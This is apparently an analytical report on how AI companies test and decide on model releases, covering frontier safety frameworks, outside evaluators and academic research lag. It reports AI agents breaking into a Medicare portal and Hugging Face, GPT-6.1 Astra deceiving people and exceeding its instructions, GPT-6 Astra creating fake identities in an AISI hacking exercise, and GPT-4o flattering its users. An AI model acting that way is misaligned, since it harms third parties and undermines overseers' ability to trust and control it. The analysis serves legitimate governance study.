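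Testing a "nearly identical" earlier version may be enough, depending on what changed and what the testers were looking for. If the company only made the answers shorter, earlier results on the model's knowledge of virology should still hold. If it ran more reinforcement learning, earlier results on the model's honesty may not. Outsiders can rarely judge this unless the company tells them what it changed.

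Companies sometimes rely on tests of a different model. Researchers can test how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on specialised examples. This takes custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. For example, the safety report for o3-mini included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI said that there was no standard requirement to fine-tune models for tests and that it documented its methods openly.

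That is a weak defence if the purpose is to learn what the new model can do. A stronger model may gain more from the same extra training, so a reassuring result for GPT-4o provides little evidence about its successors.

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a better example of reusing an earlier test. When METR tested GPT-5, it also concluded that slightly improved versions probably would not be dangerous. Three months later, it checked that Codex-Max was only a small improvement, with no changes to its design or training that would affect the risks. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. METR could do useful work in two weeks because it had already considered small improvements when it had more time.

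But a safety margin like this runs out quickly. Seven months later, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long, though METR didn't trust the newer figure. The company or its testers need to decide in advance how much improvement would make them test again.

Early testing is most useful when it continues until release. AISI tested GPT-5's biological safeguards in repeated rounds from May 2025 and met OpenAI roughly once a week, so it could report a fault, wait for OpenAI's engineers to fix it and then test the new version. A team that starts a week before launch can usually report a fault but may not have time to test the fix.

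### The case for iterative deployment

Supporters of iterative deployment argue that testers will never think of everything customers do, so a company learns more from careful use than from another month of tests. The argument holds for many faults. If a team of 100 testers needed 60 days on average to find a fault, 100,000 people searching equally well would find it in about an hour and a half.

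Most customers aren't looking for faults, so they may not notice one or bother to report it. Someone who discovers a way to misuse the model also has good reason not to tell the developer. But even a few customer reports can be valuable. OpenAI collects conversations in which users have pointed out a factual error and checks whether new models repeat it. Astra was significantly less likely to repeat these errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

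Companies can also fix some flaws quickly. After the US government's testers reported security flaws in one of OpenAI's agents in 2025, the company fixed them within one business day. When a flaw can be fixed that fast, a long delay before release would have little advantage, provided that friendly testers find the flaw before attackers do.

Delaying a release can also do harm. OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). If criminals will soon have models with similar hacking abilities, every month that defenders wait leaves them less time to fix those weaknesses before an attack. This is a good argument for releasing a model in stages, starting with defenders, but a much weaker one for releasing it quickly to everyone.

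### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI that autumn, knew its release process unusually well. He led the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿's Chinese technology report *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

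In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, Robinson argued that iterative deployment, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

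According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. He thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company.

The arithmetic roughly supports Robinson's claim, though "guarantees" is a strong word. If each release had a 5% chance of a serious failure, a company that made 12 releases would have a 46% chance of at least one. Slower testing would lower the risk of each release, and releasing less often would also lower the total risk.

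The comparison with aviation is less straightforward, because airlines and aircraft makers have also relied on trial and error and learned much of what they know from crashes. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a new AI model can fail, whereas an engineer who inspects a reactor has a fairly good idea of what can go wrong. But this seems a reason to add layers of protection, since companies need to be able to contain failures they can't predict.

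OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had just shelved a new version of Astra after it failed safety tests, which supports this claim. He said the company was also tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside evaluators and trying to detect worrying behaviour earlier in training. These changes would add some of the protection Robinson asked for, but Pusateri did not say whether staff had enough time between launches to do this work well.

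Some people online suspected Robinson's motives and said employees who resign on principle should disclose how many company shares they own. He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. Neither point is much evidence of whether he is right.

#### What the 2026 incidents show

OpenAI's record that year is a fairer test of the argument. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent broke into an Australian portal for Medicare data in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, believes OpenAI's agents made unapproved edits to its sites and that their traffic may have contributed to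 a partial outage in May.

OpenAI learned from these failures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers built a test that offered models a similar temptation on very hard problems. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI had a much better-behaved model within a couple of months of an embarrassing incident, which is how iterative deployment should work. But Astra still went too far in a different test by AISI, so the improvement didn't carry over to every situation.

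Discovering the incidents was the slow part, and a company can correct only the faults it knows about. The victims in Australia waited about three months to learn what had happened to them. That autumn, OpenAI was still searching 50 petabytes of records (50 million gigabytes) for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had notified over 100 institutions. Many of them had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and later improvements to the model do not help them.

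A longer wait before public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test inside OpenAI. METR had argued in 2025 that some of the most serious risks can arise before a model reaches the public, and that developers should ideally assess them before or during training. Proposals for compulsory waiting periods would therefore need to cover a company's own use of a model as well as its launch. If an agent can reach the internet, the company would need to assess its risks before first running it.

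## When do research findings change a release decision?

In August 2026 OpenAI held up Astra because of its hacking abilities, and in September it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results on alignment tests. But in April 2025 the company had released an update to GPT-4o even though some testers thought the model seemed off. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Findings seem most likely to change a release decision when a company has decided in advance which results would stop a launch and has a test that can produce them.

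### From a test result to a decision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the parts that developers' safety frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a testing schedule and some form of oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework illustrates how these parts fit together, because Astra went through nearly all of them.

OpenAI closely tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that improve themselves. It keeps a separate list of "research categories", which includes models that copy themselves to other computers, do badly on tests on purpose, or get around safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI does not yet understand these risks or test for them well enough. A bad result in a research category doesn't trigger the fixed requirements that apply to the three tracked risks.

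OpenAI sets thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A model can reach the Critical level for hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

Testers then look for evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws were public, so Astra might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it take full control of a well-protected operating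 system from an ordinary user's account.

Staff write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend a release, ask for stronger safeguards or advise a delay, and the company's leadership then decides.

A company can still release a model that has reached a threshold. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and in the same statement it judged the model's safeguards good enough for launch. The company requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it estimates that risk with the safeguards in place. The hardest judgement is therefore how much remaining risk to accept once a model has reached the threshold.

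Companies also decide whether a model needs a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, criticised companies for using technical definitions in this way (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

A serious fault stops a launch only if every step works. Suppose that the tests have a 90% chance of detecting a fault. If they do, there is a 90% chance that the report describes it accurately, then a 90% chance that reviewers recommend a delay, that the decision-maker agrees, and that nobody reverses the decision. The chance that the fault stops the launch is

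0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%

If the decision-maker agrees only half the time, the chance falls to 33%. Improving the tests from 90% to 99% would then raise it only to 36%. Such a company would gain much more from changing how it makes decisions than from improving its tests.

### Who has the final say

The three leading developers give the final decision to different people. The table covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

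| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who can object | The Safety Advisory Group, through its recommendation, and staff, through a policy for raising concerns | Staff, who can report possible breaches anonymously | Reviewers of the model's safety case |
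| What the board can do | Oversee decisions through a committee and reverse them | Approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not specified |
| Effect of rivals' behaviour | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own | Google's use of its own rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

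(A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and which appoints some of its directors.)

At OpenAI, the person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release is also responsible for the company's growth. Anthropic requires a second senior person to take part in the decision, which is a useful check if that person is willing to refuse. Google's arrangement is harder to assess because outsiders can't tell which official made a given decision.

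OpenAI's board has the strongest formal power of the three. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general during its 2025 restructuring, the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. But directors learn about a model mainly from the managers whose decision they might reverse, and a committee that hears of a problem two days before launch will struggle to judge it. This is another reason to let safety staff take disagreements straight to the committee.

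OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Since May 2026, the company has also had a companion document for California and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It uses legal thresholds based on computing power to help determine which models the rules cover, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently.

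### How a hacking threshold delayed Astra

OpenAI tightened security in early August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it confirmed the rating more than three weeks later. If it had waited for proof, much of the risky development work would have gone ahead under the old security rules.

OpenAI set a similar default for its own research. Its monitors raise their highest alert when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Staff from the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. So the people who want to continue have to supply the evidence, whereas the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had to prove harm to get a change.

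The August decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold on August 18. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. The staged release also held back a product the company was keen to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream.

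OpenAI faced other pressures besides the threshold. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. Staff who can easily find another job have some influence over a release, even if no framework gives it to them.

The length of the delay is also hard to determine. Axios noted at the time that OpenAI had not announced a release date, so the four weeks between the warning and the launch may include time the company would have needed anyway. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the length matters less than whether a developer takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. That seems right, but the company still chooses the standard and decides when it has met it.

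Four days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards the report described. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. Both companies could be right, because their models and safeguards differed. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and METR, which reviewed its risk claims that autumn, thought the risk was probably low but found the company's evidence far from adequate.

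### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

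OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was commercially awkward. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the model as a major expected improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. That ability may have been closely connected to the behavior that led to the cancellation, since a model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to exceed its instructions and people are less able to stop it.

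*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that OpenAI's annual developer event was due the next day and that some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the model sound powerful and attract investors. That is possible, but investors had recently reacted badly to talk of unsafe models, so this would have been a risky way to attract them.

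Deception is not one of the three risks that OpenAI tracks with published thresholds, but it is indirectly linked to one of them, hacking. Because Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI had to protect against attacks the model might start by itself as well as attacks by malicious users. It therefore treated good alignment as one of the safeguards such a model needs. A successor that deceived people and ignored the limits of its task would have weakened that safeguard.

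In the statements Ray and Jackson report, Jain named the model's failings but gave no scores or pass mark. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed a fixed standard or whether managers looked at mixed results and decided not to release it. The distinction matters for the next model because a fixed standard is harder to lower quietly when a rival is ahead.

Alignment is harder to measure than hacking ability. A working attack on a browser is clear evidence that a model can attack browsers, but a model that behaves honestly in a test may have guessed that it was being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three complementary approaches and acknowledges weaknesses in each: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or other systems try to provoke bad behaviour. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one,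 which is a reason to let bad results block a launch even if other scores look fine.

After shelving the model, OpenAI said it would use the same base model, the product of the first and often most expensive stage of training, for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision probably cost the company some weeks of sales and some of the training done after the first stage, much less than building a new model from scratch.

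GPT-6 Astra, which customers could already use, had a related fault. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published more detail on its simulated hacking exercise with the model. Astra had created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

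Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should have had to make it, because a developer has a financial interest in releasing its best model. Moving the decision to a government would remove this conflict of interest, but officials would need enough access and expertise to find faults like the one OpenAI's own staff found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The GPT-4o update

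On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The model praised poor ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28 and published a detailed explanation on May 2.

The company had run automated tests of the update's skills, such as mathematics and coding, along with the usual safety checks. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of people who had the old one. Experienced staff had talked to the model and judged how it behaved.

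OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. Managers released the new version because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague concerns. OpenAI later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

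The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. The company believes this weakened another training signal that had limited flattery. It then ran an A/B test to find out whether users liked the result. A model that has learned to please users tends to do well on such a test, so the test was unlikely to catch the fault. Only the expert testers were judging something other than whether users liked the model.

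There is still a case for the managers. If a company held back every update that made somebody uneasy, it would release very little. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. When they report unease, the chance of a serious fault is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 12%

These numbers are invented, but a 12% chance would justify spending a few days finding out what is bothering the testers, though not cancelling most updates. OpenAI could have written prompts that invited flattery and compared how the old and new versions answered them.

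OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or a model's personality as serious enough to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and to let some volunteers try models before release. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra more than a year later was consistent with that promise, although by then the company had alignment tests to support the testers' judgement.

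In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, to do more safety tests. Sam Altman explained that the company could not take the weights back once it had released them, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model in August without having announced any particular fault. It makes sense to delay on weaker evidence when a mistake is permanent. OpenAI had been less cautious with GPT-4o, whose flattery it could reverse by restoring the previous version, but restoring it could not undo the decision of someone who had already quit a job on the model's advice.

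### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic loosened

A threshold is useful only if it is still in force when a model reaches it. OpenAI changed several of its rules on April 15, 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards.

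OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, choosing instead to restrict political uses in its terms of service and look for violations after launch. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to measure before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, worried about children and people who know little about AI. The old tests probably would not have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because agreeing with people is different from changing their minds. But that update showed that a chatbot's influence on its users can become a serious problem within days.

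OpenAI also gave up its fixed target for the risk remaining after safeguards. It had previously promised not to release a model above "Medium" risk, whereas the new rules allowed it to release High and even Critical models with sufficient safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounded because the old rule counted safeguards too. OpenAI explained in 2024 that a model that crossed the Medium threshold could still be released once safeguards had brought its score back down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company also no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which was a clearer loss, but he was still glad that it had updated the framework.

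In the most controversial change, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

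OpenAI has some reason to loosen its filters if criminals can already use a rival's model to plan an attack. Refusing to help them then prevents fewer attacks, and strict filters still inconvenience honest customers. But a second unprotected model can still do harm, because it gives criminals another option if the first company closes their accounts and may be better at some parts of the attack.

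Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that the company cared more about competition than safety. An example supports their concern. Suppose three companies have safeguards that rate 9, 8 and 3 out of 10, and the two careful ones promise only to stay above the third. Both could drop to 4 and keep their promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent a fall that large, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

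Anthropic gave a similar reason when it loosened its rules in February 2026. It had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer includes the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

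This could be true if the company that pauses is much more careful than its rivals and would lose its influence over them by falling behind. But every developer can believe this about itself. A promise to pause only if others do has little force unless someone arranges for them to stop together. Anthropic also gave up the clearest example it had offered of a sacrifice for safety.

In August, OpenAI slowed Astra down while Anthropic carried on, even though OpenAI's framework contained the clause about competitors. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of these changes. But the clause may not have applied, because Anthropic had not released a comparable model without safeguards. A stronger test will be whether OpenAI still slows down when a careless rival is clearly ahead.

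### What made a finding count

The five OpenAI decisions below are too few to establish a rule, but they differ in a useful way.

| Decision | Main evidence | Standard set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' unease, against good user reactions | None for flattery | Release, then withdrawal |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | A need for more tests | None announced | Delay, then release |
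| Astra's hacking abilities, August 2026 | Tests and expert judgement | Published threshold | Delay, then release with more safeguards |
| Astra's less revealing reasoning, September 2026 | Tests of whether monitors could detect misconduct | None announced | Release, disclosure and further study |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests | Internal standard, with no published pass mark | No release |

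The two findings about GPT-6 Astra are the best comparison, because they concern the same model in the same weeks. Its hacking abilities crossed a published threshold, and OpenAI had to respond before launch. Its reasoning had also become a less reliable guide to misconduct. OpenAI called keeping that reasoning useful to monitors "a core goal" of its research, but it had not announced how much of a decline would stop a release, and it did not delay the launch.

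A good measurement is not enough without a standard, since OpenAI had many measurements of Astra's reasoning. GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a published standard is not always necessary. But when a company sets the standard in advance, safety staff don't have to start from scratch in arguing that a result is bad enough to change the decision when everyone else wants to launch. However, companies will set standards for what they can already measure. Flattery was a known risk in April 2025, but it got through because nobody had built a test for it.

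It also helps if a particular person has to answer for the decision. Jain explained publicly why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually frank, but it attributes the decision only to "we", so readers can't tell who heard the testers' doubts and set them aside. Reorganisations can also make responsibility less clear, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI has disbanded its Preparedness team.

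The decisions were probably also easier because neither required OpenAI to give up a product permanently. It could release Astra a few weeks later and reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if a finding meant abandoning a whole line of models.

Outsiders see only a small and unrepresentative share of release decisions. All five cases come from OpenAI, and they became public because the company announced them, users noticed a fault, or a journalist found out. OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Other companies may have shelved models without telling anyone. They may also have launched models against their reviewers' advice, which is even less likely to become public.

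OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing the original launch dates. When a company starts testing a model, it could record the planned launch date, then publish that date after the launch. It could also publish each year how many times its safety reviewers recommended a delay and how many times its leaders agreed. Neither figure would help an attacker, and together they would show how often the reviewers' advice affects a release decision.

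## Can university research keep pace?

University researchers usually publish a study of an AI model after its developer has released a newer one. They have far fewer chips than companies do, and a journal article often takes longer to produce than a model stays current. But other people can reuse a good test on the next model, and some questions about AI take years to answer no matter who studies them. Universities are therefore much better placed to supply methods and long-term evidence for release decisions than to judge whether a particular model is ready.

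### Chips and money

Companies now build almost all notable AI models. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which are those that set records, matter historically or attract many citations. Stanford HAI counted 87 models from industry on that list for 2025, one from academia and five from collaborations between the two. Developers released 80 of the year's 95 models without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. Academia still published 68% of AI papers in 2024, and industry about 11%.

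*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 229 first authors and on conference papers from 2022 to 2024 about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and the median project took 123 days.

Four GPUs running continuously for 123 days provide about 11,800 GPU-hours. OpenAI used about 17 times that for the measured part of Astra's automated red-teaming, which would take the same four GPUs nearly six years.

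That median includes papers from companies, but academics report much the same. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computing power in the cloud.

Some universities are much better off than others. Allen and Taufer report that among American computing departments that award PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year of data, but hardly changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles.

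More chips don't guarantee better research. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, though a stronger one for total computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases its conclusion on papers at leading language-processing conferences. The shortage of computing power mainly rules out particular studies, such as those that require retraining a frontier model.

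### Where researchers go

In 2011, new AI PhDs were as likely to go into academia as into industry, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. The number going to industry in the United States and Canada has since levelled off, with 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145, Stanford HAI reports.

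Industry still took 63% of the 2024 graduates and academia 32%. These figures cover only first jobs, so they miss people who join a company after a short postdoctoral post, as well as professors who leave. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes earlier work by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that deep learning researchers and more highly cited researchers were more likely to move to industry. A university that replaces a leading professor with two new graduates has more staff but may have lost the person who knew how to run a large project.

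Computing departments in the United States and Canada expect to grow from 6,683 faculty in 2024–25 to about 7,500 two years later, though many of these faculty don't work on AI.

Grants are getting scarcer. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants in its 2025 financial year, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. If every application had the same independent chance, a researcher would now need more than five applications on average to win one grant, up from just under four. Much of the time spent on failed applications would otherwise go to research.

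### Whose papers get cited?

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six leading American universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of an AI model, they picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they split the credit by each institution's share of the authors, so if half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half the paper and half its citations.

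The totals for all generative AI research, after this adjustment, were:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

A few companies account for most of the difference. OpenAI averaged 278 citations a paper, while Microsoft averaged 32, barely more than the University of Washington's 30. A single paper can also greatly change an average. OpenAI's average excludes the roughly 13,000 citations of its paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise it to about 480.

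Färber and Tampakis found that papers with a company author received significantly more citations and considerably more attention online. But citations measure attention, and researchers may cite a paper because they used the model it introduced, because everyone in the field knows it, or because they think it is wrong. Färber and Tampakis also describe an analysis of 15,000 conference papers from 2004 to 2016, in which Hartmann and Henkel judged the scientific quality of company and academic work to be about equal.

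A citation count also can't show whether a finding changed a product. A test that persuades a company to delay a launch may never appear in a paper. Companies may be withholding more of their work, too. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Industry contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers on Stanford HAI's list for 2022 but only six for 2024, even as companies built nearly all the leading models.

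#### Harms after release

Companies' safety papers mostly concerned alignment and testing, which usually happen before release. Academics did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Papers containing such words made up only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Companies had nine papers on medical uses and eight on misinformation, while the universities had 53 on each. Companies had six papers on effects on people's behaviour, and the universities had 16.

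Companies have the best data on harms that arise in use, because they can see what customers ask and how the model answers. They also have reasons not to publish it. Unlike a paper on a better training method, which can help sell the product, a paper on users becoming dependent on a chatbot can help someone sue. Strauss and colleagues also blame researchers' interest in unlikely but catastrophic risks. That criticism seems less persuasive, since some catastrophic harms would be impossible to correct after release.

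The gap between 4% and 6% is small, and the crude keyword search would have missed a paper on "emotional dependence" that used none of the chosen words. The data also end a month before OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, which made such harms harder to ignore. The stronger finding is that universities neglected these subjects almost as much as companies did. Professors have no product to protect, but they lack the companies' usage data.

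### A study and a model, side by side

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English. The team waits six months for a grant decision, then takes three months to hire a student and get ethical approval. The experiments and writing take 123 days, the median project length in Hao and colleagues' survey. A journal then takes 137 days to review and publish the article, the median in Gabashvili's *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026).

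| Stage | Length | Days since the application |
|---|---|---|
| Grant decision | 180 days (assumed) | 180 |
| Hiring and ethical approval | 90 days (assumed) | 270 |
| Experiments and writing | 123 days | 393 |
| Journal review and publication | 137 days | 530 |

If the team had begun its experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, the day OpenAI made the model available, its article would appear in late March 2027. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, when the team would have been less than halfway through its experiments and writing. Even if the team posted its results online as soon as they were ready, in early November, the results would be about the previous model.

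#### How old are the tested models?

Gabashvili assembled 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models, many of them in medicine. The median paper came out 474 days after the release of the newest model it tested. Among papers whose newest model had an identifiable successor, the share published after that successor's release rose from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026.

Most of the delay came before peer review. The median model was already 299 days old when a journal received the manuscript. For 81% of the articles published after a successor model's release, the successor was already out at submission.

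Other researchers have found a similar difference between routes to publication, one of which is the preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) is a small audit of 40 evaluations. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 medical publications and could date the model in about half of them.

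| Source | Slower route | Median age of newest model | Median age in preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabashvili | Journal articles | 505 days | 218 days |
| *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* | Journal articles | 395 days | 56 days |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Randomised trials | 21 months | 3 months |

Randomised trials, which assign people to different treatments by chance, are among the best ways to learn whether a medical tool helps patients. They typically take one to two years, while developers replace model families every six to nine months. Bin Tareaf and colleagues nevertheless argue that the choice of model matters more than the length of the research. They found that 62% of the trials they examined tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials seemed no further behind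 than other work.

This last comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only 22 trials and its main analysis dates a model family by its later releases. A trial that began with an early version of GPT-4 and took two years could therefore look almost up to date. Readers can't check this for half of the trials, because the researchers didn't report which version they tested.

Still, researchers often choose weaker models than they could have used. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to compare the models in 12,668 papers with the best one publicly available when the tests took place. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, or about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

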